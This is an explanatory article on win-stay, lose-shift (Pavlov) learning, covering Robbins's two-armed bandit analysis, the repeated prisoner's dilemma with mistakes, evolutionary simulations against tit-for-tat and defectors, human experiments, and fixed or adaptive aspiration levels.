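# Win-stay, lose-shift learning in repeated and multi-agent games

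## The rule, the games it is played in, and what one bit can mean

Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which game theorists also call Pavlov, is a rule for making repeated choices. A player repeats an action that has just succeeded and switches to another after a failure. The rule has drawn psychologists, biologists, economists and engineers, partly because a player following it has to remember only the last action and whether it worked. The player needs no model of the situation and need not even know that anyone else is involved. Much of the research concerns what happens when several players follow the rule at once, so that each is part of the situation the others are learning about.

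### One player, two actions

With two actions, A and B, the rule runs as follows.

1. In the first round, pick A or B at random.
2. Play it and note whether the result was a success or a failure.
3. After a success, play the same action next round. After a failure, play the other one.
4. Go back to step 2.

With more than two actions, step 3 doesn't specify which one to shift to, and a common solution is to pick at random. If payoffs are numbers, the player also needs a threshold, called the aspiration level, that separates a win from a loss.

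Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, worked out how well a lone player does with this rule. The actions are two coins. Each toss pays a dollar for heads and nothing for tails, and the player does not know the coins' chances of heads, α and β. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.4. A run on the better coin lasts until its first tails, which takes five tosses on average, while a run on the worse coin lasts about 1.7. The player therefore spends three quarters of the tosses on the better coin and gets heads 70% of the time, against 60% for someone who picks a coin blindly and 80% for someone who knows which is better. In general the long-run share of heads is

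(α + β − 2αβ) / (2 − α − β).

The rule falls furthest short of always using the better coin when one coin never lands heads and the other does so about 59% of the time. The player then earns 17.2 cents less per toss on average. Picking one coin at random and sticking to it can fall short by an average of 50 cents per toss.

So the rule beats choosing at random, but it never settles on the better coin. Unless that coin always lands heads, it will eventually land tails and the player will switch away. Robbins showed that a longer memory fixes this. His improved rule tries each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times and otherwise uses the one with the higher average so far, which makes the loss per toss shrink to zero. The waste in win-stay, lose-shift comes from the shifting, since a single tails is a poor reason to leave a coin with a long record of heads. Berry's *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*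 proves the "stay-on-a-winner" rule for a player who wants the most successes from a fixed number of tries and whose prior beliefs about the two options are independent.

### Games, best responses and resting points

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that repetition matters because a player can use the current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

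The prisoner's dilemma is the game in which researchers have studied the rule most. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Colman, Pulford and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, use these payoffs, which are typical:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
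| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The order T > R > P > S defines the prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, theorists usually also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation yields a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. In a coordination game, players do well by making the same choice. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and it hardly matters which.

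A best response is an action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. The best response to a driver who keeps left is to keep left. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is best responding. Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another. The only equilibrium of the single-round dilemma is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

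An absorbing state is a state of play that the learning process never leaves once it gets there. Suppose two WSLS players play the Prisoner's Dilemma, counting payoffs of 5 and 3 as wins and 1 and 0 as losses, and one opens with C and the other with D. The defector earns 5 and stays with D, while the cooperator earns 0 and shifts to D. In the second round both defect, earn 1 and shift to C. From the third round on, both earn 3 and keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake. Mutual cooperation is therefore absorbing here even though it is not an equilibrium of the single-round game, and the players leave mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, after one round. A learning process can thus settle on a state that is not an equilibrium, and which payoffs count as wins determines both whether it settles and whether it does so at an equilibrium.

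### From animal learning to game theory

The idea is older than game theory. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated it as the Law of Effect, under which a response that brings satisfaction becomes more likely when the situation recurs, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. He defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state of affairs that "the animal does nothing to avoid", and warned that what satisfies an animal may be bad for it. Win-stay, lose-shift is a simplified version of this law. Thorndike's bonds between situation and response strengthen or weaken by degrees, and change more when the satisfaction or discomfort is greater, whereas a WSLS player stays or switches on the basis of a single result. Thorndike also saw that timing matters. He wrote that a cat would soon form the habit of turning a button if its cage opened a second later, but almost certainly never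 would if it had to wait five hundred seconds.

Robbins came to the rule from statistics. He treated it as a first attempt at what is now called the two-armed bandit problem, which is how to choose between two options with unknown success rates. According to *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (2019), Thompson had already stated the problem in 1933, but Robbins apparently did not know of his work.

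Others rediscovered the rule several times. According to Colman and colleagues, the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley proposed it in 1959 to explain how pairs of people learn to reward each other without realizing it, Rapoport and Chammah found it again in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1965 and called it Simpleton, and the mathematicians Kraines and Kraines named it Pavlov in 1989 for its reflex-like character. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) made the rule widely known. Its evolutionary simulations favoured the rule over tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

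### Strategy, update rule, or limit on revising

By now the name covers three different things, and results about one of them need not hold for the others.

In the work of Kraines and Kraines and of Nowak and Sigmund, win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy within a single repeated game, a complete plan for playing every round against a given opponent, like tit-for-tat or always defecting. It is a memory-one strategy, meaning that the next move depends only on the previous round's outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Researchers judge the strategy by what it earns against others.

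Win-stay, lose-shift can also mean an update rule that a whole population follows. Szabó and Fáth's review for physicists, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, lists it in this sense beside rules such as copying a more successful neighbour or switching to a best response. Each player has a current strategy and drops it when the payoff is too low, taking a replacement either from the player's own set of strategies or from a neighbour. Posch's *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* (2001) analyses a large population that is paired anew each round, so nobody has a lasting partner to reward or punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, this population moves to full cooperation if players compare their last payoff with their current opponent's, and to full defection if they compare it with that of someone picked independently.

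In multi-agent learning, where several computer programs learn in a shared environment, "win-stay, lose-shift" often refers to a constraint on when a learner may change its policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or odds over actions, to each situation the learner can observe, and the learner assesses it over many rounds of play. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) describes a class of algorithms in which satisfied learners may not change their policies and unsatisfied ones are free to experiment. In the paper's own version, a learner is satisfied when it estimates that its policy is within a small margin of the best available. A joint policy is then absorbing, meaning that the learners never leave it, exactly when every learner is satisfied. Such a joint policy is an equilibrium by the learners' own estimates, which can be wrong, so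 Yongacoglu and colleagues call the equilibrium subjective.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these meanings can lead to opposite outcomes. Two Pavlov players settle on mutual cooperation because a payoff of 3 exceeds their threshold. Suppose instead that the constraint on revising applies to the single-round game and that players are satisfied only when they are best responding. Two cooperators are then both dissatisfied, since each could have had 5 by defecting, and play can settle only on mutual defection.

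### Where the bit comes from

A player who follows the basic rule acts on one bit per round, success or failure, and sometimes that bit is all the player ever sees. In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Sidowski put two people in separate rooms, each with a pair of buttons and an electrode on one hand. Every press gave the other person either points or a shock. Neither knew the payoffs, and in the strict version neither knew that there was another person. Colman and colleagues point out that this "minimal social situation" is a prisoner's dilemma with its payoffs reduced to two values, where T and R become a plus and P and S a minus. Each player's payoff then depends entirely on the other's choice, so defecting no longer has an advantage. All four combinations of actions are weak Nash equilibria, in which neither player would gain or lose by switching actions alone.

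In other models the payoff is a number, and the player privately turns it into a bit. A Pavlov player who sees 5, 3, 1 or 0 and sets the threshold between 1 and 3 makes the same moves as one who sees only a plus or a minus, but could instead move the threshold or average over several rounds. The temptation to defect also remains, because a rival whose strategy distinguishes 5 from 3 can act on the difference, and researchers compare strategies by adding up the full payoffs.

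In some algorithms, each player also broadcasts a bit to the others every round, for instance to announce whether it is satisfied. This minimal communication can provide information that a private success signal lacks. A defector who has just earned 5 learns nothing from that payoff about the other player's 0, but a broadcast from that player could reveal it. Theorists call a learning rule completely uncoupled if a player uses only their own past actions and payoffs, as in private win-stay, lose-shift. A rule that relies on other players' broadcasts is therefore not completely uncoupled.

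### Why learning together is harder than learning alone

Robbins's coins land heads with fixed probabilities α and β whatever the player does, so past tosses remain good evidence about future ones. Past moves are less reliable evidence when the other players are also learning, because their behavior can change. In most games, Szabó and Fáth write, the players "continuously restructure the landscape for each other" as they each pursue their own optimum.

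The two drivers are the simplest example of the problem. A WSLS driver who meets someone who always drives on the left fails at most once before matching them. But if two WSLS drivers meet, one starting on the left and the other on the right, both fail and both shift, so they swap sides and fail again. They keep swapping forever, because each driver's shift would work only if the other stayed on the same side.

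In the minimal social situation two learners do succeed. Their moves are those of the two Pavlov players traced above, and they reach mutual cooperation by the third round at the latest from any start. Adding a third player is enough to spoil this. Seat the players in a ring, so that each one's choice decides the payoff of the next. If the first two defect and the third cooperates, the sequence under the rule is

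DDC → DCD → CDD → DDC,

and it never ends. A short argument covers every ring with an odd number of players. A player defects next round exactly when one of two people, the player or the neighbour who decides that player's payoff, has just defected and the other has not. Count the defectors modulo 2 and each of the old defections enters twice, so from the second round on the number of defectors is always even. Universal cooperation can only follow a round in which everybody chose alike. If they all defected, an odd group would contain an odd number of defectors, which is possible only in the opening round. An odd group therefore learns nothing: it ends in cooperation only if its members happened to open unanimously, which for three players choosing at random has probability 1/4 and for five 1/16.

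Whether a ring of players reaches cooperation depends on its size, which no player can work out from their own pluses and minuses. Colman and colleagues report a 1990 proof that rings of 2, 4, 8 or any higher power of two always reach cooperation, while rings of other even sizes do so only from some openings. With six players, only 4 of the 64 possible openings lead to cooperation, and some of the others repeat every six rounds.

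Engineers often deliberately use learners that don't track the other players. Yongacoglu and colleagues use the term "independent learners" for agents that run a method designed for a single agent and treat everyone else as part of the environment. This keeps the computation manageable in large systems, where tracking every other player's state and actions would be impractical. But each learner treats its environment as fixed, when it actually changes whenever another learner revises its policy, and small empirical studies of this direct approach have had mixed results.

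People in the minimal social situation do worse than the theory predicts for two players and roughly as badly as it predicts for larger groups. In the early experiments, pairs typically made about 75% cooperative choices after 200 rounds, whereas strict followers of the rule would have reached 100% in three. In Colman and colleagues' own experiments, pairs learned slowly and larger groups rarely learned, even when the players knew that they were interacting and could talk to one another. The researchers' simulations suggest that people follow a noisy version of the rule and depart from it less often after a reward than after a failure.

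## Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes

Two WSLS players who count T and R as wins and P and S as losses reach mutual cooperation by the third round and keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake. Now suppose that in every round each player has a small probability ε of making the opposite of the intended move. Each player sees the other's actual move, and the game runs for a very long time.

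A memory-one strategy specifies the probability that a player cooperates after each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1), provided the aspiration level lies between P and R, and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). The two strategies differ only after the player has defected. A WSLS player then defects again if the opponent cooperated and switches to cooperation if the opponent defected, while a tit-for-tat player copies the opponent's last move.

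### Recovering from a mistake

Here is what happens when the second player in a cooperating pair defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | Two WSLS players | Two tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC |
| 2 (slip) | CD | CD |
| 3 | DD | DC |
| 4 | CC | CD |
| 5 | CC | DC |

The slip puts the WSLS players in the same position as a pair who open with C and D, so they are cooperating again two rounds later.

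After a mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until one of them slips again, because each copies the other's last move. The new slip is equally likely to restore cooperation or to produce mutual defection, which lasts until another slip. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, give the pair's long-run average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4 per player and round. With the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, that is 2.25, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise the average, because the slips that restore cooperation become rarer along with the slips that disrupt it.

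Two WSLS players each average about 3 − 5ε points per round, where ε is the probability that a move goes wrong. Each mistake lowers their combined score by five points, because together they earn 5 in the round with the mistake and 2 in the next, instead of 6 in each. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, each player averages about 2.995.

Misreading a move does no more harm between WSLS players than making a wrong move. A WSLS player who wrongly believes that the other has defected shifts to D, and the pair then goes through DC and DD back to CC. Sigmund (1998), in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation*, contrasts this with "contrite" tit-for-tat, whose users keep track of who is in good standing and accept punishment for their own mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from wrong moves but not from misread ones, because after a misreading the two players disagree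 about who is in good standing.

### Against unconditional cooperators and defectors

A WSLS player and a player who always cooperates will cooperate until one of them makes a mistake. If the WSLS player defects by accident, the payoff T counts as a win, so that player keeps defecting until either side makes another mistake. Spells of cooperation and exploitation therefore last equally long on average, and the WSLS player earns (R + T)/2 = 4 per round while the cooperator earns (R + S)/2 = 1.5.

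A player who always defects can exploit a WSLS player. The WSLS player cooperates, gets S, shifts to D, gets P, and shifts back to C. It keeps alternating this way, so it averages (S + P)/2 = 0.5 per round while the defector averages (T + P)/2 = 3. A tit-for-tat player would get S only once, then defect for as long as its opponent did.

The table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy in each row when mistakes are very rare. The numbers come from putting the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into the formulas that Imhof and colleagues derive.

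| | vs. always cooperate | vs. always defect | vs. tit-for-tat | vs. WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **WSLS** | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

The ability to exploit unconditional cooperators matters because it keeps them from spreading. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators do at least as well as everyone else, so they can become common, which gives defectors many players to exploit. Among WSLS players, an unconditional cooperator earns 1.5 where the others earn 3. Nowak and Sigmund count this resistance to unconditional cooperators, and so to the defectors who would follow, as one of WSLS's two advantages over tit-for-tat. The other is that WSLS corrects mistakes.

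The last column shows the weakness of WSLS. Without mistakes, always defecting earns as much against a WSLS player as WSLS does, and mistakes give the defector the advantage. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports that, with an error rate of one in a thousand, the defector earns 2.999 against a WSLS player and WSLS earns 2.995. Against a defector, another defector earns 1.003 and a WSLS player only 0.504. Defectors therefore have the higher payoff in any mix of the two strategies.

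### When a single defection does not pay

That tie at 3 is a product of the particular payoffs. To see when WSLS players can deter defection, take two of them who are cooperating and let one consider defecting once, on purpose, and then returning to the rule. The deviation pays T now and P in the next round, after which both cooperate again. Sticking to the rule pays R in both rounds. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that the player puts on a payoff one round later, or equally the probability that there will be another round. The defection does not pay if

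T + δP < R + δR, that is, if δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

A discount factor is less than 1, so the condition can hold only if T − R is smaller than R − P, which means T + P < 2R. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the required factor is (T − 3)/2. At T = 5 it is 1, so WSLS cannot deter defection by any player who discounts the future. At T = 4 it is 1/2, so WSLS deters defection if the chance of another round exceeds one half, which means the game lasts more than two rounds on average.

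The same inequality rules out gains from other deviations. A player who defects forever gets T, P, T, P and so on, receiving T and P instead of R and R every two rounds. After mutual defection, a player who defects again while the partner returns to C also gets T and then P instead of R and R. After a one-sided defection, the rule prescribes D for both, and a player who cooperates instead gets S rather than P and delays the recovery by a round. So if the inequality holds, WSLS is a best response to itself after every history, including those that began with a slip, which makes it a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

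Tit-for-tat usually fails this test, as Imhof and colleagues point out. Suppose that T = 5 and one of two tit-for-tat players has just defected by mistake. If the other player retaliates, as the rule requires, the retaliator's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. Letting the mistake pass brings 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ exceeds 2/3. A player considering deliberate defection faces the same choice of payoffs, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only when δ exceeds 2/3. Players patient enough to be deterred would therefore do better not to retaliate themselves.

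For T = 5, one remedy is to punish defection for longer. In a single round of mutual defection, the defector loses 2 points, the same amount it gained by defecting. Over two rounds it loses 2δ + 2δ², which is more than 2 when δ is above about 0.62. Sigmund reports that simulations which allowed longer memories usually ended with strategies similar to Pavlov or with variants that defect twice in a row after a mistake. However, the extra round of punishment also follows accidental defections, which raises the pair's combined loss from each mistake from five points to nine.

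### Nowak and Sigmund's simulations

Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 evolutionary simulations allowed strategies with any four cooperation probabilities, rather than starting from named strategies. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) describes the design. Each of 40 runs began with a population that cooperated at random, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A strategy's share of the next generation depended on its average payoff against the current mix of strategies. About once every hundred generations, the researchers added a small quantity of a new strategy with randomly drawn probabilities.

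In the run that Brembs reproduces, defectors took over after some sharp early shifts. At around generation 92,000, a strategy close to tit-for-tat invaded, and a more generous version soon replaced it. Increasingly forgiving players drifted in and defectors returned, this time mostly using "Grim", (0.999, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), whose users stop cooperating after any defection. Tit-for-tat invaded again and gave way to (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), a near copy of WSLS, which was still in place at generation ten million. More than 80% of the runs ended with a strategy close to WSLS, and the rest with generous tit-for-tat.

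The last of the four evolved probabilities, 0.946, is far enough below 1 to matter. At T = 5, permanent defection exactly breaks even against strict WSLS, earning 3 per round. Against a player who returns to cooperation after mutual defection only 94.6% of the time, a permanent defector earns about 2.95, while two such players still average about 2.99 with each other. A slightly lower chance of resuming cooperation is thus enough to keep defectors out. Brembs makes the same point with 0.995 as the last probability and calls that variant stable against unconditional defection.

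### How large the benefit has to be

Imhof and colleagues replaced simulation with an exact calculation for a few strategies. In their basic game, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The condition T + P < 2R becomes b > 2c.

The population has a fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to a constant plus its average payoff in the game, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Very occasionally the offspring adopts a different strategy. The calculation shows which strategy almost everyone uses almost all of the time when the population is large and mutations are rare.

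| Strategies available | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Always defect, tit-for-tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, WSLS, with or without always cooperate | WSLS if b > 3c, otherwise always defect |
| All four | WSLS if b > 2c, otherwise always defect |

The threshold of 3c applies when game payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. When the effect is large, b must reach about 3.6c in the contest between WSLS and defectors.

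Both thresholds follow from a few payoffs. Two WSLS players earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a WSLS player meets a defector, the defector earns b/2 and the WSLS player earns −c/2. WSLS players can resist defectors once they are the majority if b − c > b/2, which gives b > 2c. To take over from defectors without tit-for-tat, WSLS must also do better than defection in a population split evenly between the two, which requires (b − c) − c/2 > b/2, or b > 3c. Tit-for-tat removes the need for this stricter condition because it can spread quickly among defectors. WSLS players then earn as much against tit-for-tat players as tit-for-tat players earn against each other, and twice as much against other WSLS players, so tit-for-tat never wins the four-way contest.

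### Whether any strategy is stable

Adding one strategy to the list reverses the outcome of the contest between tit-for-tat and defection, so a longer list might change it again. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) consider all possible strategies and conclude that none is safe from invasion. For any equilibrium, some mutant earns exactly as much as the residents, spreads by chance, and lets in another mutant that could not have invaded alone. Populations therefore cycle between cooperation and defection. Without mistakes, unconditional cooperators are such a mutant among WSLS players, because the two kinds behave identically until a defector arrives.

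Mistakes weaken this argument because they make players with different strategies behave differently. An unconditional cooperator that was harmless without mistakes now loses half of the available payoff. Imhof and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Fudenberg and Maskin that WSLS is evolutionarily stable in repeated games with errors against all strategies of finite complexity, while tit-for-tat is not. Such a result still depends on the payoffs, as the defectors at T = 5 show.

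Researchers who study only a few strategies have to justify their choice. Ochea (2012), in *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics*, found that the success of WSLS seemed to depend on the absence of unconditional cooperators, whereas their presence makes no difference in Imhof and colleagues' calculation. The disagreement may come from the different lists of strategies or from how Ochea's players learn, which is by switching, imperfectly, towards whatever did best recently. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) proposes three principles for choosing strategies, the first being that they should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. By that standard, results from the full set of memory-one strategies deserve more weight than results from three or four favourites. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), which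 covers the full set, players evolve to behave much like WSLS when cooperation has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, but mostly defect when the cost is 0.6.

### Learning a strategy by watching

In these models, offspring inherit a strategy or imitators copy it without error, but people who learn from others see only moves. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) models a newcomer who watches a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. The newcomer knows that this strategy is one of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, works out which ones fit the observed moves, and picks the best response. The benefit of cooperation is 1 and its cost is c.

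If the newcomer could identify the strategy, three populations would reproduce themselves. Unconditional defectors always would, and users of Grim would if c is above 1/3. WSLS players, the only ones of the three who cooperate, would if c is at most 1/2, which is the condition b ≥ 2c again.

Now suppose that slips are too rare for the newcomer to learn how people react to them. A population of defectors then looks the same as one that uses Grim or one that uses (0, 1, 1, 0), which cooperates only after exactly one player has defected. If the newcomer considers all three equally likely, its best choice is WSLS for any c below 16/33, or about 0.48, so universal defection no longer reproduces itself.

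A population of WSLS players is just as hard to identify, because it looks like one of unconditional cooperators or one that uses (1, 1, 1, 0), both of which are easy to exploit. The newcomer sticks with WSLS only if c is below 2/9, which means the benefit must be more than 4.5 times the cost. When c is between 2/9 and 16/33, the best responses in Kim and colleagues' analysis cycle from WSLS to (0, 0, 0, 1), then to unconditional defection, and back to WSLS.

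The escape from defection depends heavily on the newcomer's initial beliefs. Of the three strategies that could explain constant defection, only (0, 1, 1, 0) has WSLS as its best response, and it is hard to see why someone surrounded by defectors would think it as likely as plain defection. Kim and colleagues also examine unequal beliefs and find that WSLS remains the best choice for most of these beliefs when the cost is low. Protecting an existing WSLS population requires less unusual assumptions but a much higher benefit.

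### Generous tit-for-tat as a rival

When players make mistakes, strict tit-for-tat is of little use except for getting cooperation started. Generous tit-for-tat is a more serious competitor. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. Szabó and Fáth give the best q, when mistakes are rare, as the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs, these are 1/3 and 1/2, so q should be 1/3.

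They also simulated 225 strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Defectors dominated at first, and then a strategy close to tit-for-tat took over. Increasingly generous versions followed, cooperating after 8%, 15% and 22% of defections, until that share levelled off near one third. The simulation could not include WSLS, which also depends on the player's own last move.

After a slip, two players using generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 take three rounds on average to resume cooperation. Together they lose one point in each disturbed round, for a total of three, while a WSLS pair loses five. A permanent defector also gets less per round from the generous player (2.33 points) than from a WSLS player (3 points). Whether generous tit-for-tat is less efficient at correcting mistakes, as Imhof and colleagues describe it, depends on q and on the payoffs. In their game, a WSLS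 pair loses 3(b − c) after a slip and a generous pair loses (b − c)/q, so the losses are equal at q = 1/3.

Generous players do worse than WSLS players at dealing with unconditional cooperators, whom they never exploit and who can therefore accumulate. This can let defectors return, as in Nowak and Sigmund's run, where generosity was followed by leniency and then by defection. Numerical results from Imhof and colleagues, for a population of 10,000, suggest where the boundary between the two strategies lies. With b = 2c and generosity q = 1/10, the population spends 67% of the time in generous tit-for-tat, 30% in unconditional defection and 2% in WSLS. WSLS has 94% with b = 2.5c and nearly 100% with b = 3c. A little generosity can thus sustain cooperation at benefits too low for WSLS, but generosity of 1/2 cannot, since defectors then hold 89% at b = 2c.

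In Ochea's model, when a population contains only WSLS and generous tit-for-tat, each strategy does best against its own kind, so their starting shares determine which one takes over. Generous tit-for-tat needs to start with about 70% of the population to do so.

The case for WSLS is weaker still when players take turns instead of moving at the same time. Each player then compares their own last move with the other's most recent one and cooperates if they match. Starting from steady cooperation, one accidental defection produces the sequence

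C, C, **D**, D, C, D, D, C, D, D, …

The pattern never returns to two cooperative moves in a row. Both players can see the same bad result and change course together only when they move simultaneously. In the alternating game of *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), two WSLS players earn 106.5 each, barely more than two tit-for-tat players, while two unconditional cooperators earn 190. Two players using "Forgiver", who punish a defection once and then offer cooperation again, earn 174.8. Other simulations of alternating play that Sigmund surveys favour "Firm But Fair", whose users defect only after an unprovoked defection. Alternating play is a large exception because many exchanges of favours in nature work by turns, as when a well-fed vampire bat feeds a hungry one.

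### What people do

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the two strategies on human players. According to Frozen Evolution, an online text on evolutionary biology, the players were 58 first-year biology students in Bern who played for money. Cooperation dominated in both versions of the game. About 70% of the players behaved roughly like Pavlov and 30% like generous tit-for-tat, and they kept the same style when the timing changed. As the theory predicts, the Pavlovian players did better when moves were simultaneous, and the generous players did better when moves alternated.

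The Pavlovian players, however, lost less to defectors than strict WSLS players would have, and they were quicker to exploit cooperators. A player who stops offering cooperation to a persistent defector must be remembering more than the last round. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people take their own last move into account, but not that they follow (1, 0, 0, 1) exactly.

Later work has tried to infer strategies from players' moves without choosing the candidates in advance. *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (2022) grouped players by their behaviour and estimated a memory-one strategy for each group. Among people who kept the same partner, it found some who resembled each of the four strategies in the payoff table above. It also found that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people still learning the game,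 so estimates from short experiments may be unreliable.

In *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, Horita (2020) had forty students play 42 rounds with a fixed partner and showed them the opposite of their partner's actual move in a quarter of cases. The students knew that such errors could happen but not how often. A statistical model that used both players' last moves predicted cooperation better than one that used only the partner's, which counts against pure tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation made further cooperation more likely, as WSLS implies. But mutual defection made cooperation less likely, although WSLS implies that players should switch to cooperating after it.

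Horita added the errors partly because WSLS should do well when mistakes occur, but the game was not very favourable to it. Each player could keep 20 yen or turn it into 40 for the partner, so the payoffs were 60, 40, 20 and 0, and the one-defection condition again requires a discount factor above 1. The false signals were also so frequent that two strict WSLS players would have cooperated in only 56% of rounds. Students who abandoned the rule may therefore have had good reason to. Still, they leaned towards Grim in how they acted after mutual defection, where WSLS returns to cooperation and Grim does not.

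## Where the line between winning and losing is drawn

In the prisoner's dilemma, win-stay, lose-shift amounts to (1, 0, 0, 1) only for some aspiration levels. A player who counts the single point from mutual defection as a win follows the same rule but plays (1, 0, 0, 0), which is Grim. Horita's students, who leaned towards Grim after mutual defection, may have been following win-stay, lose-shift with a lower aspiration level.

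### A fixed aspiration level

The level can lie in five places relative to the four payoffs, and the rule produces a different memory-one strategy in each. In the table, both players have the same level, a payoff equal to the level counts as a win, and neither player makes mistakes. The last column gives each player's average payoff per round when the opening moves are random.

| Aspiration level | Wins | Strategy | What two such players do | Average |
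|---|---|---|---|---|
| S or lower | T, R, P, S | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Repeat their opening moves forever | 2.25 |
| Above S, up to P | T, R, P | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Keep cooperating if both opened with C, otherwise defect forever | 1.5 |
| Above P, up to R | T, R | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Cooperate from the third round at the latest | 3 |
| Above R, up to T | T | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 2 |
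| Above T | None | (0, 0, 1, 1) | Switch every round, between CC and DD or between CD and DC | 2.25 |

With a level above R, the players never settle, because at most one of them can earn 5 in a given round and the other always shifts. With a level of P or lower, they settle too easily, because mutual defection counts as a success and neither has a reason to look for anything better. The second row is the worst of the five, because the only outcome the players abandon there is one-sided defection, which they leave for mutual defection.

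Mistakes make that row even worse. A single slip turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection, because the exploited player shifts to D and both players are then content to stay there. A player who slips during mutual defection earns 0 and shifts back to D, so only two simultaneous slips restore cooperation. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the pair leaves mutual cooperation with a probability of about 2ε per round and mutual defection with a probability of about ε², so both cooperate in only about ε/2 of rounds. At one mistake per thousand moves, that is about one round in two thousand. Mutual defection is therefore the stochastically stable state for these players, while mutual cooperation is the stable state for players with a level between P and R.

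A player gains nothing by raising their level if the partner's stays low. Suppose one player has a level of 2 and the other a level of 0.5. Unless both open with C, they reach mutual defection by the second round. The second player then keeps defecting, so the first averages 0.5, as any WSLS player does against an unconditional defector, while the second averages 3. If the first player's level had also been 0.5, they would have earned 1.

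### Levels that move with experience

A player who doesn't know the payoffs cannot deliberately place the level between P and R. An obvious remedy is to let past payoffs set it. After each round, the player compares the payoff with the current level A, decides whether to stay or shift, and then updates the level:

new A = A + η(payoff − A).

The updating rate η lies between 0 and 1, so the level is a weighted average of past payoffs in which recent ones count most.

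Suppose two players have cooperated for so long that both their aspiration levels have reached 3, and one then defects by mistake. With η = 0.1, the defector's payoff of 5 raises that player's level to 3.2, and the partner's payoff of 0 lowers the partner's level to 2.7. Both players defect in the next round, which disappoints them and lowers their levels to 2.98 and 2.53. They then return to cooperation, and the payoff of 3 satisfies them both again.

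Fast updating prevents this recovery. If η is 2/3 or more, a single payoff of 0 lowers the exploited player's level to 1 or less, so that player counts mutual defection as a win and stays with D. At η = 1, where the level equals the last payoff, the pair then cycles through CD, DD, DC and DD, and each player averages 1.75.

Slow updating fails when the temptation is large. With T = 5.5 and η = 0.1, the defector's level is still 3.025 when cooperation resumes, so a payoff of 3 counts as a loss and the player defects again. This repeats every three rounds. In general, a slow updater's level ends above R after such a slip if T + P > 2R. WSLS deters deliberate defection only if the reverse holds, T + P < 2R.

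Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1999), in *The efficiency of adapting aspiration levels*, asked when adjusting aspiration levels, through learning or natural selection, leads to an efficient outcome, or in their terms, when satisficing (settling for what is good enough) becomes optimizing. Their results for two-player, two-action games suggest that rules based only on a player's own payoff cannot suffice in a large variety of social interactions. The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty, since a player who has earned 5 has good reason to expect more than 3.

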